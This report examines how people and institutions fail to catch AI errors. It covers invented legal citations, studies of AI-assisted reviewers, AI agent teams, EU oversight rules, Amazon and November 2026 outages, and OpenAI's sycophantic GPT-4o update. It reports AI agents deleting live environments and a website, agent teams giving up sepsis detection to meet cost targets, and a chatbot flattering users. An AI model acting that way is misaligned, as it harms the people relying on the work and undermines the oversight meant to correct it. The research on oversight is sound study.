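The perfect score for nonexistent cases is less impressive than it looks, because Liu and colleagues ensured these citations were false by using series of law reports that do not exist. Chatbots often name a real series when they invent a citation, so their inventions may be harder to spot. Page numbers were difficult partly because free databases often omit them.

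Gaps in free databases also caused false alarms. The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that could not be found in CourtListener, a free archive of American court decisions. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of these, and an older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged 66%.

Liu and colleagues also tested a newer system, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model. It had a precision of 76.1% and a recall of 62.8%, for an F1 of 68.8%. For every 100 errors, it would miss 37 and produce about 83 alerts, only 20 of them false. A busy clerk might prefer it to GPT-5, while a lawyer checking a brief before filing might accept more false alarms to catch more errors.

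In Demir's test of more recent models, a Google model's answer was accepted only when a second, cheaper model agreed. This halved the Google model's wrong citations, but a person had to review more questions.

### Did sanctions, rules or checkers reduce the problem?

Penalties have risen considerably since Castel fined the *Mata* lawyers $5,000. Vaquill found one American case in which a lawyer's fines and costs exceeded $110,000, although the median in cases with a recorded sum was $3,000. In October 2026 a New York judge who had already imposed case-ending sanctions ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Sanctions did not stop the number of known American cases involving lawyers from rising throughout 2024 and 2025, but they may have prevented a larger rise, since AI use was also growing.

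Charlotin attributes the apparent decline in 2026 mainly to better models and tools. The Princeton team's results support this only partly. The team gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If better technology explains the decline, the improvement must have come from newer models, paid versions or search tools.

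Some courts now require people to certify that they have checked their citations. Florida's Supreme Court added such a rule in late May 2026 (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). In July a judge in Georgia's Fulton County issued a *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Emadi, 2026), which also covers proposed orders like the one in Payne's case. Both measures came too late to explain the dip in the second quarter, and cases kept increasing in 2025 despite earlier orders by other judges. The Fifth Circuit considered and rejected a certification rule.

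A certificate is useful only if the person who signs it reads the cases. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a Delaware lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

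Free citation checkers were available before the sharpest rise in cases. In 2024, Free Law Project, the charity behind CourtListener, launched a tool for developers that can check every citation in a brief against a database of more than 18 million citations. Canada has a free database with nearly complete coverage of recent decisions, yet Canadian lawyers also appear in Charlotin's list. A free tool evidently isn't enough if people don't know they need it. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen documents at or before filing, which would not rely on the drafter to run the check.

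Such screening would work best against nonexistent cases. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 cases in the database involved a real decision cited for something it did not support. A basic lookup tool would not flag those citations, so someone would still have to read each decision.

### Could an invented precedent spread?

Most of the harm so far has come from thousands of separate mistakes that wasted opponents' and courts' time and money. One person's invented case seldom leads to another's. The known incidents are also a small part of the courts' work. By June 2026 Lexis had flagged 673 federal decisions that discussed suspected hallucinations, while federal courts had about 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025. Charlotin told AFP in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers win despite their fake citations because their underlying argument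 is right.

An invented precedent could do wider damage if later courts relied on it. This risk arose in *Mata* when Castel attached one of the fake decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis at first copied the decision's full text into their databases and added links to the other fake cases it cited. Within days they replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a decision about the dangers of hallucinated cases. Westlaw and Lexis now put notices on decisions that discuss suspected fakes.

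*Varghese* was famous, however, and an unnoticed fake could behave differently. Whether it spreads depends on how many courts encounter it and how many of them catch it. Suppose that each ruling based on an invented case leads three later courts to consider using it, and that 70% of them discover the problem:

new faulty rulings per faulty ruling = 3 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.9

The error gradually dies out if each ruling that contains it leads, on average, to fewer than one new ruling that repeats it. If only 60% of the courts discovered the error, each ruling would lead to 1.2 new ones and the error would spread. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Trial court orders also do not generally bind other courts, which limits how far most errors could spread.

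An invented precedent is harder to detect once a judge's order relies on it, because the order itself is real. Before the March 2026 hearing, a lawyer could have cited the trial judge's order in Payne's case, and a citation checker would have found nothing wrong with the reference. Someone would have had to look up the cases the order relied on to discover the problem.

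## An experiment on people checking AI answers with AI help

A court clerk who uses software to look for invented citations is checking one AI system with the help of another. AI developers face a similar task on a much larger scale. They rely on human judgements to train their models and catch harmful behaviour, but the models' outputs keep getting longer and harder to judge. One proposed remedy is to give the people checking them an AI assistant. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested two such assistants in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* and found that people who used them corrected fewer of the AI's errors.

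### How the experiment worked

The team collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The 3,957 questions covered six domains: factual knowledge, reasoning, human preferences, bias, deception by AI systems and unsafe actions by AI agents. For example, a question might ask whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, or whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive. The researchers chose question types with reliable reference answers on which a test model scored below 70%, so that there would be enough errors to study.

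Some people answered the questions alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason, in random order and with the model's top answer unmarked. A third group used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which split each question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the researchers took the most common answer as the human verdict. Both models also answered the questions by themselves, so the researchers could separate the questions each model got right from those it got wrong.

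| | All questions | Questions the model got wrong | Questions the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | about 76% |
| People with Sonnet's suggestions | 61.7% | 20.6% | about 84% |
| People alone, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | about 78% |
| People with Gemini's subtasks | 64.5% | 21.8% | about 89% |

With Sonnet's help, overall accuracy hardly moved because a gain and a loss nearly cancelled out. Sonnet answered 65.3% of the questions correctly and 34.7% wrongly. People's accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher on the questions it got right and 16.1 points lower on those it got wrong:

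change in accuracy = 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 percentage points

The share of the AI's errors that people caught fell from more than a third to about a fifth. Overall accuracy doesn't show this drop, just as it didn't in the invented example of the radiologist.

People often chose a wrong answer even when the right one was on the screen. When Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first but also listed the correct one, people who picked from the list chose the correct answer only 11% of the time in one set of deception questions and 16% of the time in the preference questions. They could not see the ranking, so Sonnet's written reasons may have persuaded them, or the same cases may have misled both people and model.

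One preference question asked which of two nearly identical replies about music a user had liked better. The user had preferred the reply that ended by asking about a film they had watched, and all three people working alone chose it. Sonnet's comments described the film question as out of place, which was a reasonable objection because the researchers had left out the earlier conversation. All three people who read those comments chose the wrong reply, as did all three who used Gemini's subtasks.

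Gemini's method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but in one set of factual questions the model filled in 96% of the subtasks. People therefore mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own.

Results varied widely between tasks. Accuracy on the bias questions was more than 30 percentage points higher with either assistant. On one set of factual questions, it was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions, perhaps because Sonnet could not search the web and some people working alone may have. When people judged detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, they were right 89.7% of the time alone, 81.2% with Sonnet and 84.9% with Gemini. They judged safe plans more accurately with either assistant than alone.

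Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not prove that the assistance caused the differences. They ran the conditions as separate studies and cannot show that participants were randomly assigned to them. Differences in ability alone probably don't explain the results, since less able people should have done worse on every kind of question, and the aided groups did better where the model was right. Small differences in method can still distort such comparisons. In early data for one set of factual questions, unaided people had supplied about seven answers per question and aided people about three. The team removed the extra data because a vote among seven people is usually more accurate than a vote among three.

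### The unused opportunity

If people and a model make different mistakes, an organisation could in principle use each where it is right. Shi and colleagues define the "opportunity" as the share of all questions that people get right and the model gets wrong. The "risk" is the share that the model gets right and people get wrong. For Sonnet and people working alone, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%. A perfect selector, which always picks the correct answer if either side has it, would reach:

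ceiling = model accuracy + opportunity = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

With Sonnet's help, people correctly answered only 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. The opportunity was therefore about 7.1% (0.347 × 20.6%), and the ceiling was lower, at about 72.4%.

A perfect selector would have to know the answers already, so the researchers tried practical rules, such as using whichever answer came with more confidence. They tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points lower than always using the more accurate of the two sources. Some combinations did better, and across all the test questions the best rules added about one point.

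These rules gained so little because confidence was a poor guide to correctness. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, Sonnet's stated confidence would be higher for the right one about 73% of the time, and Gemini's about 68%. Agreement among the human raters would be higher for the right one about 64% of the time, and chance would give 50%. A model can also repeat the same mistake every time. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five runs in 39 cases where people had the right one, so a rule based on consistency kept the wrong answer.

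An assistant that shows people search results and evidence, but not its own verdict, may avoid some of these losses. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it helped them this way.

### Programmers who missed silent defects

People can actively check an AI's work and still miss its errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers short tasks to complete with a coding agent, which writes and edits code on request. The agent's code was correct in some tasks and visibly failed an automatic check in others. In the rest, it had a silent defect, an error the check did not detect. The researchers had told the programmers that the check covered only basic functions.

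The programmers fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than others.

In 65 of the 71 attempts, the programmers did more than run the automatic check, but much of this extra work could not have exposed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A programmer could rerun the supplied example, or ask the agent to check its own code, without discovering this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the balance should then be zero.

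In 35 attempts the programmers produced evidence that could expose the defect. In five of these they didn't realise what the evidence meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

Seeing the agent fail may have made the programmers more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. The catch rate also rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after the programmers had seen how their earlier solutions performed, though practice could explain part of the rise.

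The catch rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. They also had no group that reviewed the same code believing a person had written it, so the experiment can't show whether programmers missed the defects because they trusted AI or because such defects are hard to find in anyone's code.

### Does it matter that the advice comes from an AI?

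*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolated the effect of telling teachers that an AI system, rather than a colleague, had marked a student's work. In the experiment, 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student's exercise with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. Each teacher was randomly assigned to read that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark. Teachers also saw which of the student's five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too generous.

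When the mark was too harsh and supposedly came from a colleague, the teachers' own marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair one. The AI label increased this distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference.

Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, they can conclude that the AI label caused the difference, which Shi and colleagues could not conclude about their assistants. But the effect is small compared with the error that remained under either label. The suggested mark was three points off, and teachers who thought it came from a colleague corrected only a little over half of that error. As in the earlier experiment with doctors, much of what looks like trust in AI may be a more general tendency to stay close to any suggestion.

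Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect of the AI label mainly to a belief that the AI was competent. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because teachers answered the questions about competence only after grading the exercise, and on average they rated the human grader as more able. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. These differences between groups are uncertain, but they give schools no reason to assume that the teachers who are keenest to use AI will check its work most carefully.

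### Can a second AI do the checking?

A second model is cheaper than a person and does not get tired, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Shi and colleagues measured this overlap as a correlation, which is 0 when two sources err independently and 1 when they err on exactly the same questions. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between people and a model. Correlated errors are also a concern in financial markets, where many traders may use similar models.

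Suppose two sources each get 35% of questions wrong. The share that both get wrong is:

both wrong = 0.35² + correlation × 0.35 × 0.65

With a correlation of 0.60, both models would be wrong on about 26% of all questions, and the second model would be right on only about 26% of the first model's errors. With a correlation of 0.41, a person and the first model would both be wrong on about 22% of questions, and the person would be right on about 38% of the model's errors. The real results followed the same pattern. People working alone corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did in seven of the eight question sets, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. This comparison covers only two models, and other models' errors might be less correlated.

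A model can be a much better checker when it has conclusive evidence. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The material always included a customer review that exposed the error. On average, the models rejected more than 99% of the wrong recommendations and nearly always named the broken requirement.

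Some of the models also rejected many correct recommendations, especially when the recommendation came with a longer account of how carefully another AI had supposedly checked it. One model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as that account grew more detailed. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described reduced the problem, and the longer accounts barely affected the two most advanced models tested. The experiment provides little evidence about errors such as the programmers' silent defects, where the checker must first work out what evidence to look for.

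### Teams of AI agents

An organisation might divide a job among several AI agents and expect them to catch each other's mistakes. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. Both were told to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

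Nobody could meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that treated only the 27 patients needed to pass 95% would cost:

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and the teams usually gave less weight to safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

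Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients and, when they noticed, to try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The researchers observed the behaviours but did not control them, so this figure does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

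The explanation also fitted less well on a second task, in which the agents had to build a news recommender that attracted readers while limiting misinformation. The same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on that task, at 3 points.

Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. All the models came from Anthropic, so agents from other developers may behave differently.

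### What Article 14 asks of human reviewers

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the law mentions by name.

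These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

The experiments give little reason to think that awareness will be enough. The programmers knew that the automatic check was incomplete but still missed most of the silent defects, and a 20-hour course did not fully protect doctors from planted errors. In the journal version of *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that by focusing on providers, the law does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the employer decides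 how much time a reviewer has for each case.

Like the United Nations panel, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that effective oversight has no clear standard.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A second person helps more when the two make different mistakes. If each misses 40% of false matches, both will miss 16% when their errors are independent, but up to 40% when the same lookalikes fool them both.

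Before the Act became law, Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argued more broadly that people cannot do the checking that human-oversight policies require (Green, 2022). He said the policies therefore create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for harm. He proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their planned human oversight works. They could adopt the algorithm only after democratic review and approval.

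Human checking does work in some cases, despite the criticism. People working alone correctly answered more than a third of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, and radiologists in the Swedish screening trial found more cancers with AI than without it. Human oversight can also give people affected by a decision someone to appeal to and make a named official responsible for it. This defence is weaker if the official lacks the time or knowledge to overrule the system, because the official may then be blamed for a fault that the vendor was better placed to prevent.

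Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a person's presence is not enough. Regulators could make effectiveness measurable by adopting Green's demand for evidence. A provider could ask reviewers to judge cases with known errors, some with the system's suggestions and some without, and report what share of the errors they caught in each condition. If reviewers caught 37% of the errors without suggestions and 21% with them, as in the comparison with Sonnet, the provider would have good reason to make them record their own answer before seeing the system's.

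## AI coding tools and service outages at Amazon

The programmers who missed silent defects were working on practice tasks, so their mistakes did no harm. Amazon's engineers use similar AI tools on software that millions of customers depend on. Journalists linked several Amazon outages between December 2025 and March 2026 to those tools, but the company disputes much of their reporting. The public record consists mainly of leaked documents, unnamed sources and Amazon's statements.

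### The Kiro outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other organisations. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that one of its systems had been down for 13 hours in December, after engineers let an Amazon coding agent called Kiro make changes to it. According to the report, which Reuters summarised, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" on which the service ran.

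Amazon blamed user error, saying someone had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions that determines what a person or program may change. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer enquiries about it. According to The Decoder, the company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

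The two accounts are largely compatible. The wrong permissions explain how a tool could delete the environment, but not why it did. An engineer with the same permissions could have caused the same outage, as Amazon argued, but might also have hesitated before deleting a live system. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is a sensible precaution on either account.

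*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a smaller case in which human and AI mistakes also combined. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because of a set-up mistake on his new laptop, the agent treated the live site as a duplicate and deleted it, along with years of course data. AWS support helped him recover the data. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish.

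### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in early March, according to the Financial Times. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* gives the reported losses from two of them: about 120,000 orders on 2 March, when customers saw wrong delivery times, and another 6.3 million orders on 5 March, when a six-hour outage kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices.

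An internal document for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

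Amazon replied that the incidents were unrelated to one another, that only one involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving AI tools, an engineer had followed wrong advice that a tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said its systems then let the engineer's error have a wider effect than it should have. It also said AWS was not involved in the incidents.

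Amazon and the press also disagreed about whether the company had introduced new approval rules. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied adding approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. But according to NDTV, leaked documents describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems, during which engineers had to document changes more fully and get two reviews. If these rules covered every change to those systems, with or without AI, Amazon's denial could be accurate even though many engineers faced new approvals.

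A similar difference in wording may explain much of the dispute about causes. An engineer who changes a setting by hand on a chatbot's advice makes an AI-assisted change without using AI-written code. Amazon's reply also covered about a week of incidents, while the internal document described a trend over several months. Both accounts could be right, but the number of earlier incidents that involved AI would still be unknown. It is also unclear whether someone deleted the reference because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

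The incident involving AI was probably one of the less costly ones. A forum post, *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, quotes a Business Insider report that an internal review named Amazon's AI assistant Q as a primary contributor to the 2 March incident. If this was the incident with the outdated wiki, it accounted for about 2% of the orders reportedly lost on the two days:

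120,000 ÷ (120,000 + 6,300,000) ≈ 0.02

Disputed claims can still enter the research record as facts. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, attributes the outages to poorly reviewed AI-generated code and includes AWS among the affected services. Amazon denies both claims. The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated", so anyone counting incidents from such a database should check the original reports.

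### From an outdated page to a failed service

Amazon's own account still describes overreliance, because the engineer followed the AI tool's wrong advice. That is an error of commission, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

The error began with a page that the engineer's colleagues had presumably written to explain how a system worked. Such a page can become wrong when someone changes the system without updating the page. The AI tool based its advice on the page, the engineer followed the advice, and Amazon's systems failed to contain the resulting error. Updating the page, checking the advice against the live system or limiting the reach of the change could have prevented the outage or made it smaller.

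The engineer might have made the same mistake by reading the wiki without AI, but someone who opens an old page may notice the date of the last edit or a reference to software the company no longer uses. An AI tool's answer can leave out those clues. Fortune (2026) describes a related problem with AI agents that reason for too long without checking the system they are working on. Their assumptions about its state become less accurate, and they then issue commands based on them.

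Following the advice may have felt reasonable if the tool was usually right, but even rare errors can justify a check when a mistake is expensive. Suppose the advice is wrong once in 1,000 times, and each wrong change costs 120,000 orders. An engineer who skips a check that would have caught the error loses an average of 120 orders per change:

0.001 × 120,000 = 120

Ten minutes of checking would easily be worthwhile.

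Amazon's other safeguards were also weak. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, an extract from Business Insider's reporting, gives Treadwell's explanation for the wider run of incidents. Some changes spread broadly because the software that distributes them lacked suitable safeguards. In other cases, the requirement for two people to authorise a change was missing or had been bypassed. These weaknesses would let an engineer's mistake spread as far as an AI tool's.

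### Perrow's two conditions

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, even when staff are competent and careful. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. They are also tightly coupled, with so little slack that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can work out what is happening.

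Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which was both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled. A problem in one university department seldom stops the others from teaching.

Large software services often meet both conditions. Hundreds of programs may depend on one another, and when a server fails, other software automatically sends its work elsewhere within seconds. One example is the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026, which hit 74 countries according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. A defect that Microsoft had introduced in a July update stayed dormant for months. It took effect when Microsoft Teams switched to backup systems while gateway capacity was down by 14%, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft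 Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). More than 80% of the affected gateway servers then failed.

A simplified example shows how two harmless events can combine. Suppose 100 servers can each handle 10 units of traffic, and the normal total is 800 units. Fourteen servers go out of use, traffic rises by 10%, or both happen at once:

fewer servers: 800 ÷ 86 ≈ 9.3 units each

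more traffic: 880 ÷ 100 = 8.8 units each

both: 880 ÷ 86 ≈ 10.2 units each

The servers can cope with either event but not both. When one overloaded server fails, its traffic moves to the remaining 85, which then carry about 10.4 units each and are even more likely to fail. Engineers who tested each event separately would have found no problem. Microsoft's tests had a further weakness. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, its newer servers proved more vulnerable than those in its test labs.

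Other researchers have objected that Perrow was too pessimistic, because aircraft carriers and air traffic control run complex, tightly coupled operations with few serious accidents. Their staff train constantly, report small errors and can stop an operation that looks unsafe. Software companies can also loosen the coupling, for example by releasing a change to 1% of servers and waiting before releasing it to the rest. Treadwell's plan to add "controlled friction" to important changes at Amazon had the same purpose.

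Perrow's theory fits Microsoft's outage better than Amazon's wiki incident. He distinguished accidents caused by unexpected interactions from the more common kind, in which a component or safeguard fails. An unchecked change that reaches too many systems looks more like the second kind. Amazon could probably have contained it with ordinary precautions, so there is no reason to treat that outage as inevitable.

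### More code for the same reviewers

AI tools can increase the number of changes much faster than a company can add experienced reviewers. Suppose a team has 50 hours a week to review 100 changes, or 30 minutes for each. The changes contain an average of 0.5 defects, and reviewers catch 60% of them. AI tools then double the number of changes, which leaves 15 minutes for each, and the catch rate drops to 40%. The formula for uncaught errors gives the number of defects that get through:

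before: 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 20

after: 200 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 60

Three times as many defects reach customers, even though the AI-assisted code is no worse than before. To keep the number at 20, reviewers would have to catch 80% of defects in half the time.

Good measurements of this effect are scarce. Nolan reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that passed a prominent coding test. A company that relied on automatic tests alone would have accepted all of them. But models have improved quickly since that study, which dates from March 2026 or earlier.

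Other figures come from companies that sell a remedy. CodeRabbit, a code-review firm, analysed 470 proposed changes to open-source software in late 2025 and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code, though not every flagged issue would cause a failure. Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders in July and August 2026. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of them had experienced an incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The leaders also said that their engineers averaged 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. These hours are weak evidence of added strain, because they are managers' estimates and are not compared with hours from before AI.

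An Amazon engineer told Nolan that some people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". One anonymous engineer's account cannot establish how common this is at a company of Amazon's size. AI can also help review code, and Treadwell planned to use both fixed rules and AI agents as safeguards. However, correlated errors would limit what an AI reviewer catches.

To find out whether AI-assisted changes are riskier, a company would need to know how many changes involve AI as well as how many incidents do. Suppose one of Amazon's four incidents in early March involved AI:

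relative risk = (AI incidents ÷ AI-assisted changes) ÷ (other incidents ÷ other changes)

AI-assisted changes were three times as likely as others to cause an incident if they made up 10% of all changes, but only a third as likely if they made up 50%. Four incidents are too few to show whether AI-assisted changes are riskier, but Amazon could count both changes and incidents over a longer period. Without those counts, the company's remark that it has seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools is hard to interpret.

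### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's outage was one of several between 11 and 17 November 2026 that led many people to suspect AI. The table gives the causes that organisations and officials named, as reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) and *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026).

| Organisation | Date | Stated cause | Reported link to AI |
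|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 11 or 12 November (reports differ) | Dormant defect, extra traffic and reduced capacity | Microsoft ruled it out |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 13 November | Flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment | None |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Software bug | Disputed: possible rushed patches for flaws that AI had found |
| Apple | 17 November | Internal update | None |
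| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | Repairs to PHP, a common programming language | AI had helped to find flaws in PHP |

The US government and the companies found no evidence that a cyberattack caused the outages, and the government saw no sign that the outages were linked to each other. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggested that AI systems that write and change code could be contributing, but no organisation has confirmed this for any of the five outages.

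A cluster of outages can also be a coincidence. Downdetector, a service that collects users' reports of problems, received nearly 6 million reports from the United States in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But it recorded three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five. If outages happen independently at the typical rate, about one week in nine will have three or more. The November outages attracted more attention than most because they stopped flights and payments.

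The best-supported link between AI and outages is indirect. AI tools find security flaws in software much faster than people can, and attackers have similar tools, so organisations rush to install patches. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in working on flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

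More fixes also create more possible interactions. A set of 170 fixes contains 14,365 pairs, while a set of 1,400 contains 979,300, or 68 times as many. The fixes in most pairs cannot affect each other because they concern unrelated products, but nobody has time to test every pair that might interact.

The NSA's outage has the clearest connection to patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems failed to restart as expected after staff patched PHP. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA sent most employees home and that its classified network appeared to be working again by 20 November. AI had recently helped researchers find many flaws in PHP, but *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) notes that it was unknown whether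 AI or people had found the one the NSA was patching.

The evidence about the banks is weaker. Three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that bank executives had privately blamed rushed patches when talking with members of Congress, and a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner gave Forlini a similar explanation. Those accounts may come from the same conversations, so they don't necessarily confirm each other. JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed only a software bug, which could be a fault in a patch or an unrelated fault.

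AI probably contributed to the NSA's outage by helping create the pressure to patch, but there is no good evidence that AI-written code caused any of the November outages. Patching more slowly might not have been safer, because attackers could have exploited the flaws in the meantime. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs rather than letting it collapse.

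The pressure to patch can also make technically unconnected failures happen at the same time. When AI finds a serious flaw in software as common as PHP, thousands of organisations have reason to change their systems within the same few days, with less time for testing. An investigator looking for a shared bug or attacker would correctly report that the resulting outages were separate.

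## The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

A language model's answers can get worse without an outage or slowdown, so a fault may reach millions of people before anyone is sure it exists. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, because the update had made the chatbot sycophantic, or overly flattering and agreeable. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the first of OpenAI's two post-mortems.

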